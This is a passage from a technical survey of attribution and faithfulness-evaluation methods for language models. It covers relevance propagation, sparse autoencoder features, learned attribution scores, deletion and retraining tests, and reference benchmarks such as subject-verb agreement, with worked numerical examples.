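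The choice of attribution method also affects the results. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. On the same example, its scores for heads and blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with those of relevance patching. The two methods' neuron sets for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, where 1 means identical sets.

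One response is to score groups of neurons. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* defines the relevance of any group, within a layer or across several, as the total relevance of all the network paths that pass through it. If 0.3 of the relevance passes through a neuron in layer 8 and 0.12 passes through both that neuron and one in layer 3, the layer-3 neuron accounts for 40% of the later one's relevance. The framework fixes the total at one in every layer, which makes scores from different layers comparable. Existing methods don't guarantee a constant total, because biases can absorb different amounts of relevance as it moves back through the network. The study demonstrated the framework on an image classifier. People still have to decide which neurons to group and how to label the groups.

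### Sparse autoencoder features

Another response is to replace neurons with units that a second network has learned. A sparse autoencoder takes the residual stream vector $h$ at one layer and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, $a_i$ is its activation, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant vector. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single thing, but training doesn't label the features. Usually a person or another language model writes each label after reading the texts that activate the feature most, so the doubts about naming neurons by activation apply here too.

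*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether a feature's attribution score predicts the effect of changing that feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran film reviews through GPT-2 Small and trained a simple classifier to predict whether a review was positive from a dictionary of 32,768 features at layer 7. They then used SHAP, software for estimating Shapley values, to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output, and averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews.

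The causal test increased one feature at a time at the last token and measured the change in the model's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". It covered 116 features that the classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. "Importance" compares only their sizes, while "direction" includes the sign.

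| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP therefore only weakly indicated which features had large effects, and did not indicate whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative. Its results were similar when the classifier was a small neural network (0.279 and −0.157). SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

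The near-zero figure for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score on one review is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. If the weight is 2 and the average is 1, a review with an activation of 3 scores 4, and one with an activation of 0 scores −2. Averaged over many reviews, the positive and negative scores nearly cancel, and the sign of what remains depends on chance differences between the reviews and the background sample. The classifier's weights keep their sign, which may be why they did better.

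Scores for individual reviews don't have this problem, and they matched the direction of the effects better. Among active features, their average correlation with the effect of removing the feature was 0.144, against −0.311 for the averaged scores. The correlation is still low, perhaps partly because SHAP explained the added classifier, while Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects on GPT-2's own output. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful".

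They also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change in sentiment. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP distinguished the features whose activation had changed from other features with an AUROC of 79.2%. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUROC was 52.0%, close to chance, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of those pairs. The scores were better at detecting the presence of a sentiment than at explaining its absence. These results come from one small, old model and one task, and they test SHAP on a classifier, not LRP on the model itself.

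### Directions named by the vocabulary

Without using an autoencoder, the J-lens (J for Jacobian) finds directions that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. It replaces all the layers above a chosen point with one linear map, obtained by averaging gradients over many texts, and then applies the unembedding matrix. The output is a ranked list of words for any residual stream vector. The R-lens does the same calculation with LRP coefficients instead of plain gradients. It holds the normalisation divisors constant and changes the rules for the feed-forward blocks, but leaves attention unchanged in ordinary models.

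The change matters most in early layers, where gradients pass through many steps and errors build up. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens lists "Japan" at layer 2 for the word "sushi", while the J-lens first lists it at layer 14. Concepts are named with words from the vocabulary, so nobody has to interpret examples, but a concept without a single-word name is harder to find.

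To check the names, its developers took prompts with a known intermediate step, such as Japan in this case, and counted how often the word for that step appeared among the top ten. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest ones. They also removed the R-lens direction for the intermediate word on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, this reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did, which suggests that the model was using the information. A direction could also stand for something less concrete, such as uncertainty, but then the vocabulary may have no suitable word and we would need a different check.

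### Learning the scores

The methods so far calculate scores from a formula and test them afterwards. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that learns the scores by training on the test itself. Like patching, it starts with pairs of prompts. It then looks for one ordering of the units such that the model's answer stays the same when the first few units are kept and the rest take their values from the second prompt.

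Every unit begins with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random budget $k$ and gives unit $i$ a weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $s_i$ is the unit's score, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. A unit with a weight of 0.7 gets 70% of its normal value and 30% of its value from the second prompt. The method runs the model with these mixtures, measures how well it preserves the original answer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

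With three units whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Raising the budget increases every weight but never changes their order, so the set for a smaller budget is contained in the set for a larger one. The same scores can therefore be used for circuits of any size.

The units can be attention heads, neurons, sparse autoencoder features or connections between components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well the selected parts preserve a model's behaviour. On its leaderboard, the version of the method for connections scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Because the benchmark's score has no upper limit and mostly reflects large sets of units, Arora and colleagues added a measure called compactness, which rewards small sets. On compactness, their method beat integrated gradients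 for some kinds of unit and was slightly behind for others.

AttnLRP was among the formula-based methods whose rankings were closest to the learned ones. Weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned rankings much more on feed-forward blocks than on attention heads. This fits the large gains that relevance patching made on feed-forward outputs.

Learned scores also have drawbacks. In the comparison across finer units, the researchers used 5,000 training steps per task, while LRP needs one backward pass per prompt. Training produces a single ranking for the whole task, which can't explain why the model gave an unusual answer to a particular question. It also doesn't produce names for the units, so the selected set can only be labelled by its task, such as "subtraction". But two attention heads that ranked highly for subtraction also ranked highly for addition and for questions about months,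 so a label taken from any one of these tasks would be too narrow.

### Concept words in the prompt

Some methods use "concept" to mean a word in the prompt rather than a unit inside the model. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) do this with ConceptX in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*. ConceptX uses a language-processing library to pick out content words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and ranks them by their number of connections in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between everyday concepts. Because each concept is a word, ConceptX does not require interpreting neurons and works on models whose internals are hidden.

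To score a word $c$, ConceptX changes random selections of the concept words, generates a new response each time, and compares its meaning with a reference text $t$:

$$\phi(c) = \text{mean}_{S \ni c} \, v(S) - \text{mean}_{S \not\ni c} \, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \cos\big( E(f(S)),\, E(t) \big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of concept words left in place, $f(S)$ is the response, and $E$ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it isn't. The method can remove a word by deleting it, swapping it for an antonym, or replacing it with a neutral word from GPT-4o mini that keeps the sentence grammatical.

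The reference text is usually the model's original response. It can also be an aspect such as "harmful", in which case the scores show which words push the response towards that aspect. Unlike a log-probability target, this target is largely unaffected by paraphrases of the original answer.

Amara and colleagues checked the scores on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and were designed to produce stereotyped answers. They expected the gender word to rank near the top. ConceptX ranked it first or second in more than half the cases for all three models tested, compared with less than 10% for TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token. Part of this gap arises because ConceptX leaves out function words, so the gender word has fewer competitors. The version of ConceptX that used "woman" or "man" as its aspect ranked the gender word first almost twice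 as often as the version that used the original response, but it had an advantage because its reference text was the word it was supposed to find.

Changing the highest-scoring word gives a test that doesn't depend on such expectations. In one experiment, the researchers removed that word from film reviews and measured how far a separate classifier's sentiment probability moved:

| Word chosen by | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
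|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| ConceptX, deleting words | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| ConceptX, neutral replacements | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 |

TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX on Gemma. Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma relied more on words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX never scores. This is a serious gap for a method concerned with meaning, since "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Asking another model to name the decisive word worked best for both Gemma and Mistral. But the classifier measured the sentiment of the edited sentence, so a method can score well by finding emotive words as well as by finding the words that Gemma or Mistral had used.

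ConceptX was more useful against prompts designed to make Mistral-7B give harmful answers. Without a defence, 46.3% of the attacks succeeded. Removing the word that ConceptX ranked highest cut this to 24.2%, compared with 31.2% for TokenSHAP and 38.3% for a random word. Removing the word chosen by GPT-4o mini worked slightly better, at 23.3%, and a standard reminder to behave responsibly reduced the rate to 22.3% without identifying any word.

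ConceptX and CRP can explain the same answer differently without contradicting each other. For the ice bear prompt, ConceptX could show that "ice" and "bear" steer the response towards the Arctic, but not that the model represents coldness while producing it. An internal unit can represent a concept that no word in the prompt names, which is the main reason to examine these units, even though it is hard to name what they represent.

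## Testing attributions by deleting or keeping text

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts of an input and records how far the target falls. The result depends on how much text the test removes and how.

### Two measures and two curves

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text tasks in which people had marked the supporting evidence, introduced two measures that later work still uses. Let $R$ be the highest-scoring units of an input $x$, and $F$ the target:

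$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = F(x) - F(R)$$

Here $x \setminus R$ is the input without those units, and $F(R)$ is the target when the model gets only $R$. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the target should fall when $R$ is removed. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because $R$ alone should keep the target near its original value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies that the target stays fixed throughout. If a classifier switches from "positive" to "negative" after the removal, $F$ is still its score for "positive".

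Both results depend on the size of $R$, so researchers often average over several sizes. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the log-probability of an answer as its target. It averages over sizes from the top one to the top five tokens in short contexts, and from the top 1% to the top 5% of tokens in long ones.

A deletion curve covers every size by removing one unit at a time, starting with either the most or the least relevant. The mean gap between the two curves summarises both, and a larger gap is better:

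$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \Big( F\big(x_k^{\text{least}}\big) - F\big(x_k^{\text{most}}\big) \Big)$$

where $x_k^{\text{most}}$ is the text without its $k$ most relevant units and $x_k^{\text{least}}$ is the text without its $k$ least relevant ones. Take a text of three words and a target of 10:

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6.25 |
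| Most relevant first | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The comprehensiveness of the top word is $10 - 4 = 6$. Its sufficiency is $10 - 6 = 4$. The output of 6 comes from the other curve, because keeping only the top word means removing the two least relevant ones. Random scores have an average gap of zero because a random order is as likely as its reverse. Achtibat and colleagues reported gaps of this kind, measured as areas, for AttnLRP on film reviews and Wikipedia.

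Deletion curves use only the order of the scores. Scores of 6, 3 and 1 produce the same curves as scores of 100, 2 and 1, although only the first set matches the effects in the example. Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include in their survey, also checks the sizes. For removals of random sets $S$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_S \Big[ \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - \big( F(x) - F(x \setminus S) \big) \Big)^2 \Big]$$

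where $\phi_i$ is the score of unit $i$. Removing the top two words lowers the target by 9. The first set of scores predicts exactly 9, while the second predicts 102.

### Ways to remove a word

A test can drop a word and close the gap, put a mask or a zero embedding in its place, or substitute another word. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared dropping with substitution. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced it with tokens from other examples. They then measured how much of the prediction survived, relative to an empty input:

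$$\text{Retention} = \frac{F(R) - F(\varnothing)}{F(x) - F(\varnothing)}$$

In one example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive and an empty review 50%. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 72%, which retains 79% of the 28-point difference. Filling the other positions with unrelated words lowers the probability to 61% and retention to 39%.

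The full study covered seven models with at most 8 billion parameters, four English datasets, and scores from attention weights and gradients. For each explanation, Basu and Chakraborty computed a win rate, the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that it beat. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention scores of a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with substitution, so the same scores would pass one test and fail the other. For a Qwen 2.5 model on that task, the rates were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, substitution usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves only fragments.

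The random sets matter as much as the choice of removal, because deleting almost any text does some damage. In a related test on written reasoning steps, the steps selected for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews beat only 20% of random selections, despite a high comprehensiveness of 0.86. The main study tested 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method with deletion, and 18 had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty describe these explanations as worse than random, but half of them had rates between 45% and 50%, so "no better than random" would describe those more fairly.

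Some tests remove text at random, keeping each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise setting the embedding to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods with higher average scores then keep more text. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and another scores them 0.81, 0.64 and 0.25, the squares of those numbers. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2.2 words on average and the second keeps 1.7. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen value, which in this example would make the two methods' scores identical.

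After removing text, a test can either let the model recalculate its attention weights or freeze them at their original values. Only the first version includes a word's effect on where attention goes. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, which is closer to what the second version measures, so the choice of version could favor one form of layer-wise relevance propagation over another.

### Target and unit

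Suppose that deleting a sentence lowers the probability of an answer from 99.9% to 99%. A curve of probabilities barely moves, and the model will almost certainly give the same answer. But the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the answer's probability divided by the probability of everything else, fall from 6.9 to 4.6. Probability is therefore the better target for testing whether the answer would survive the deletion, while log-odds are better for detecting traces of influence.

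The effects of deleting single words carry over from one language model to another less well than the effects of deleting sentences. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of deletion across models and found that its measure of agreement had a median of 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The gap was about as large in comparisons between open models with deterministic outputs, so random variation in commercial services doesn't explain it.

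### Text unlike the training data

In all these tests, the model's output may change because the remaining text is broken, rather than because evidence was removed. "Gorgeous seductive", for example, is unlike the reviews the model was trained on. An attribution method could therefore score well by picking the words whose absence makes the text look strangest.

One response is to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, for image classifiers. The researchers removed from every example the inputs that a method ranked highest, trained a new model on the rest, and measured its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each method and each amount removed. Because the new model has learned from incomplete examples, a fall in accuracy means the removed parts held useful information. Sarpong and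 Commey also describe the reverse test, in which the new model gets only the highest-ranked parts and should still learn the task.

However, the retrained model may work differently from the original. Suppose a classifier relies on "gorgeous" and ignores "seductive", and the two words usually occur together. A correct attribution ranks "gorgeous" first. Once "gorgeous" is deleted from the data, the new model can learn to use "seductive" and stay just as accurate, so the correct attribution fails the test. According to the 2018 benchmark paper, accuracy might not fall until every redundant input is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test has a persistent bias linked to how blurry an attribution map is. Retraining also takes far too much computation for large language models.

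The second reply is to get the model used to missing text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with masked fine-tuning, which trains the model on inputs with some tokens masked. The test then masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the remaining tokens, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. The scores must be recalculated because a repeated word may start to matter only after its other mention is masked. The scores count as faithful only if performance falls below its level with random masking.

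Fine-tuning still changes the model, though much less than training a new one. Basu and Chakraborty object that a test run after fine-tuning evaluates the fine-tuned model, while an audit is usually about the model in use. This objection seems decisive for a model that a company has already released, but it doesn't apply if the original training included masking.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, made these concerns part of the definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an attribution:

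- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word, to within a set tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training included inputs or internal states changed in that way.

Agreement means that $|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$, where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in a logit, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change predicted from the scores, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. A deletion test on an ordinary language model can check agreement, but it fails on validity.

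To satisfy both conditions, the researchers built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns to fill in masked tokens within blocks of text instead of always predicting the next token, so a mask already stands for missing information. The researchers compute input scores with integrated gradients, using the mask's embedding as the baseline. They also pass the model's final internal vector through a layer that splits it into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Because the output is a linear function of this vector, each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

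The four measures of interpretability that they report all concern the concept layer:

| Measure | Before the last 150 billion training tokens | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Share of the logit from concepts, by absolute size | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

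The share of 0.876 includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean a person could interpret 88% of the prediction. Agreement for input attributions requires comparing the input scores with the effect of masking words, which none of the four measures does.

Training a model with the mask doesn't guarantee that integrated gradients will agree with masking tests. When two words provide the same evidence, integrated gradients can give each of them half the credit, even though masking either one alone doesn't change the output. The path from the mask to the word also passes through mixtures of their embeddings, which the model doesn't see in training.

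Madsen and colleagues did find evidence that validity matters when they edited concepts. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of concepts never became active, no matter how strongly they were added to the model's internal vectors. The researchers blamed this on the lack of such edits in training, so they added short training phases that included them. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the average quality of the edited output from 0.989 to 1.139 on a scale of 0 to 2, but the presence of the intended concept rose only from 1.208 to 1.244.

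### Answers from memory

A language model can also replace deleted evidence with what it learned in training. Suppose a prompt states that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then asks for the capital. The model will answer "Canberra" with or without the statement. A deletion test would count this against any explanation that highlighted the statement, even if the model had used the statement to answer. Here too, two sources carry the same evidence, but deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove the one in the model's weights. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this reliance on memory as one reason to distrust such tests for large language models.

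A false statement in the prompt makes it possible to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's training. If the prompt says that Australia's capital is Perth and the model answers "Perth", the answer must have come from the prompt, and deleting the statement should change it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* runs its faithfulness tests on contexts that conflict with what the model has learned. The results may not carry over to ordinary documents, most of which agree with what the model has learned.

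### A sentence-level test without access to the model

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to models that return only text. They choose a sentence $y$ from the original response and a set $R$ of prompt sentences that supposedly led to it. The model then writes one new response from $R$ alone and another from the rest of the prompt, and a scoring function $f$ measures how much of $y$ each one retains:

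$$\text{Gap} = f(\text{response to } R,\; y) - f(\text{response to } x \setminus R,\; y)$$

The first term is their sufficiency and the second is their comprehensiveness. Both measure what remains, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. *ERASER* uses the reverse convention because it measures what is lost.

The paper's own method, ESCI, trains a small network on a model's prompts and responses to identify which sentences belong together. A second network learns from the first to select prompt sentences. Training takes 20,000 queries to the language model, but explaining a prompt afterward takes none. The paper's version of LIME uses about 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

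The study covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini. To test plausibility, the researchers compared ESCI's choices with those of other language models on HC3, a collection of everyday, medical and legal questions. They ran the deletion test on WikiBio, where the model had to write a biography using only a list of facts. The table gives the gaps for Llama with three scoring functions: a separate model's judgement of whether the new text implies $y$, the similarity in meaning between the new text and $y$, and the rescaled log-likelihood of $y$.

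| Source of the selection | Implication | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching words in the prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |

Simple word matching is nearly the worst method in the first column and by far the best in the last. Rezaee and colleagues use implication as the standard and say that ESCI beats a model's explanation of its own output by that measure. This is true for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own selections had a gap of 0.289, compared with 0.228 for ESCI.

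The implication score compares only implication with contradiction and ignores the judging model's third category, "neutral", so a text unrelated to $y$ can score about 0.5. When the researchers removed ESCI's selection from Llama's prompts, the score was 0.512. They attribute such values to the model's memory, but responses that left out the fact could also produce them.

The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. With the log-likelihood score, a method that selected the entire prompt would get a perfect gap of 1 without explaining anything. For a random half of the prompt, the expected gap is zero because the two halves are interchangeable, so the negative gaps for random choice probably mean those selections were small. Comparing methods on selections of equal size would remove this ambiguity. Huang and Chan do this, as do Basu and Chakraborty.

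### Methods that are themselves deletions

When $R$ is a single word, its comprehensiveness equals its leave-one-out effect, provided the scores and the test use the same target, unit and kind of removal. No method can then beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness. This follows from the definitions, so it is not evidence that leave-one-out describes the model better than a gradient method does.

Leave-one-out isn't guaranteed this advantage when the test removes several words, because deleting one word at a time misses redundancy between words. Deletion curves can therefore disagree with leave-one-out effects. The advantage can still be large, as when Walker and Ewetz use the same end-of-text token to compute leave-one-out scores and to delete sentences in the test. Their main comparison is fair because CAGE and its rival start from the same scores, but comparing leave-one-out with integrated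 gradients on that test would be unfair.

Rezaee and colleagues call this problem circular evaluation. They compare methods that use a model's internals only on the implication score, because some of those methods already use log-likelihoods to compute their scores. The evaluation then no longer measures the quantity those methods use, but it still deletes text as they do. On the implication score for Llama, LIME with access to log-likelihoods reached 0.149 and leave-one-out reached 0.123, both ahead of ESCI's 0.108. A stricter test would also remove text in a different way from the method it is testing. The circularity isn't a problem for someone who uses leave-one-out only to learn what happens when a sentence is deleted.

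### What others need to repeat a test

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions:

1. The model and the target.
2. The unit, and any rescaling or smoothing of the scores.
3. The baseline.
4. What it means for a part of the input to be absent.
5. The path or the sampling scheme.
6. The mathematical properties that the method has or lacks, such as completeness.
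7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error.
8. Whether the scores change when the model has random weights or has learned from shuffled labels.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, meaning how much the scores change after a small change to the input.
10. Known weaknesses that apply to the case.

The checklist's eighth item catches methods that produce similar attributions regardless of what the model has learned, though passing it doesn't make a method faithful. For a deletion test, a study should also state how much text it removed at each step, whether it recalculated the scores during the test, and how random selections of the same size performed. If the model generates text, the study should say whether the model wrote a new response each time or only scored the original one. The checklist covers the baseline used to calculate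 the scores but has no separate entry for the replacement text used in the test, even though changing only that text moved a win rate by 44 points in Basu and Chakraborty's study.

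## Testing attributions against reference answers and equivalent networks

Deletion tests give different results depending on how they remove text. Some researchers therefore compare attribution scores with evidence they already know is decisive. Others compare the scores of two networks whose explanations should either match or differ.

### A task with known evidence

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys". Arras and colleagues built a benchmark on this rule from about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite number, like "cabinet", between the subject and the verb. A model that relied on the nearest noun would choose "is", so a model that chooses "are" has probably used "keys", and a good attribution should rank "keys" first. The researchers used a parser, software that analyses grammar, to find the subjects.

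Following Yin and Neubig, the researchers compute attributions for the logit of the verb form the model chose minus the logit of the other form. This difference isolates the evidence about grammatical number.

The benchmark compares five methods: CP-LRP, AttnLRP, gradient times input, the size of the gradient alone, and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit divides the logit among the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. It then traces the attention blocks' share back to the input tokens, holding the attention weights fixed. It doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' share, so its token scores don't add up to the logit.

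The models chose the right verb form for 92% to 97% of sentences, and Arras and colleagues scored the methods only on those sentences. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a subject ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
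| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient size | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

BERT reads the text on both sides of the verb, while GPT-2 and Llama read only the text before it. BERT's inputs are about three times as long as a result, which makes the subject harder to find by chance. The figures are therefore comparable only within a model family.

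The best method differs between model families. AttnLRP is well ahead on Llama, but on GPT-2 it comes third, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain this. Llama's gated feed-forward blocks may be part of the reason, since AttnLRP and CP-LRP treat gates differently and GPT-2 has none. But AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which has no gates either. It therefore makes sense to test a method on the kind of model it will be used to explain.

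The choice of measure also matters. On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 88% of sentences but gave it only 39% of the positive relevance. Under another measure, a score was correct if it was positive for the subject, or zero or negative for any other token. Gradient times input did best, with 50% to 61% of tokens correct, compared with 50% for random scores and 33% to 41% for AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues concluded that this expectation about signs was wrong. They are probably right, but they judged the reference by the methods it was supposed to test.

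### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers can be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues built a similar benchmark in 2023, but they always marked the first subject in the sentence, even when the verb belonged to a later one. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

Even with correct labels, the model may use other evidence. In "These keys to the cabinet are", "These" also shows that the verb should be plural. If the model relied on it, a faithful attribution would rank "These" first, and the benchmark would count that as an error. About two thirds of the correct verbs are plural, so a model might also lean towards the plural by default, which no word in the sentence would explain. Nouns of the opposite number, such as "cabinet", rule out only the shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun. The benchmark therefore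 still measures plausibility, although the grammar gives an unusually good reason to expect the plausible answer to be faithful too.

On less controlled tasks, models can depart much further from what people expect. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still chose the same option as before 64.0% of the time, and in most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Human annotators would mark the question as essential because a person would need it to answer, but an attribution that gave it little weight might describe this model correctly.

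The experiment shows that a low score for the question doesn't prove that the attribution method is bad. The model may still have used the questions when it had them, since the passage and the options may contain the same evidence.

### Two networks, one function

Some consistency tests change the input slightly and check whether the attribution scores stay similar. Ju and colleagues point out that the model may reach the same answer for the changed input in a different way, in which case the scores should change. With only two possible answers, even random reasoning would often give the same answer for both inputs.

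A stricter test is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same scores to any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give the same output for every input. They argue that something as trivial as the starting values can determine which of two equivalent sets of weights training reaches, and that an explanation shouldn't depend on which set that was.

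You et al. showed that AttnLRP fails this test with the function $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. A network can start by multiplying either the first two numbers or the last two. At each multiplication, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor.

Suppose the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$. The last step multiplies 6 by 4, so $x_3$ and the product $x_1 x_2$ each get a relevance of 12. The product's 12 then splits equally, giving $x_1$ and $x_2$ 6 each. If the network computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ instead, the last step multiplies 2 by 12, so $x_1$ gets a relevance of 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

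| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero makes the output zero, so each leave-one-out effect is 24 in both networks. AttnLRP's attributions also sum to 24 in both, but which input appears most important depends on where the brackets are.

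Gradients avoid this problem because, by the chain rule, the gradients of the intermediate steps always combine into the same overall gradient, however one divides the function into steps. LRP replaces some of these gradients with other ratios, and Sundararajan and colleagues observe that such ratios don't generally combine this way.

To see whether the problem also appears in a trained network, You and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The output is then the product of three matrices, and a network can compute it as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values. The researchers built one network of each kind, gave both the same weights, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks reached 85% accuracy.

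AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each had a correlation of 1 between the networks. But integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, which is further from agreement than AttnLRP's correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. A method's scores can therefore agree perfectly across equivalent networks and still poorly predict the effect of removing a pixel.

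Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them, and You et al. say only that it may have the same problem. Invariance is a reasonable requirement for scores of words in a prompt, because a claim that one word mattered twice as much as another shouldn't depend on the order of multiplication. It is the wrong requirement for scores of internal units, because two equivalent networks need not contain the same neurons.

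### CP-LRP, AttnLRP and leave-one-out on BERT

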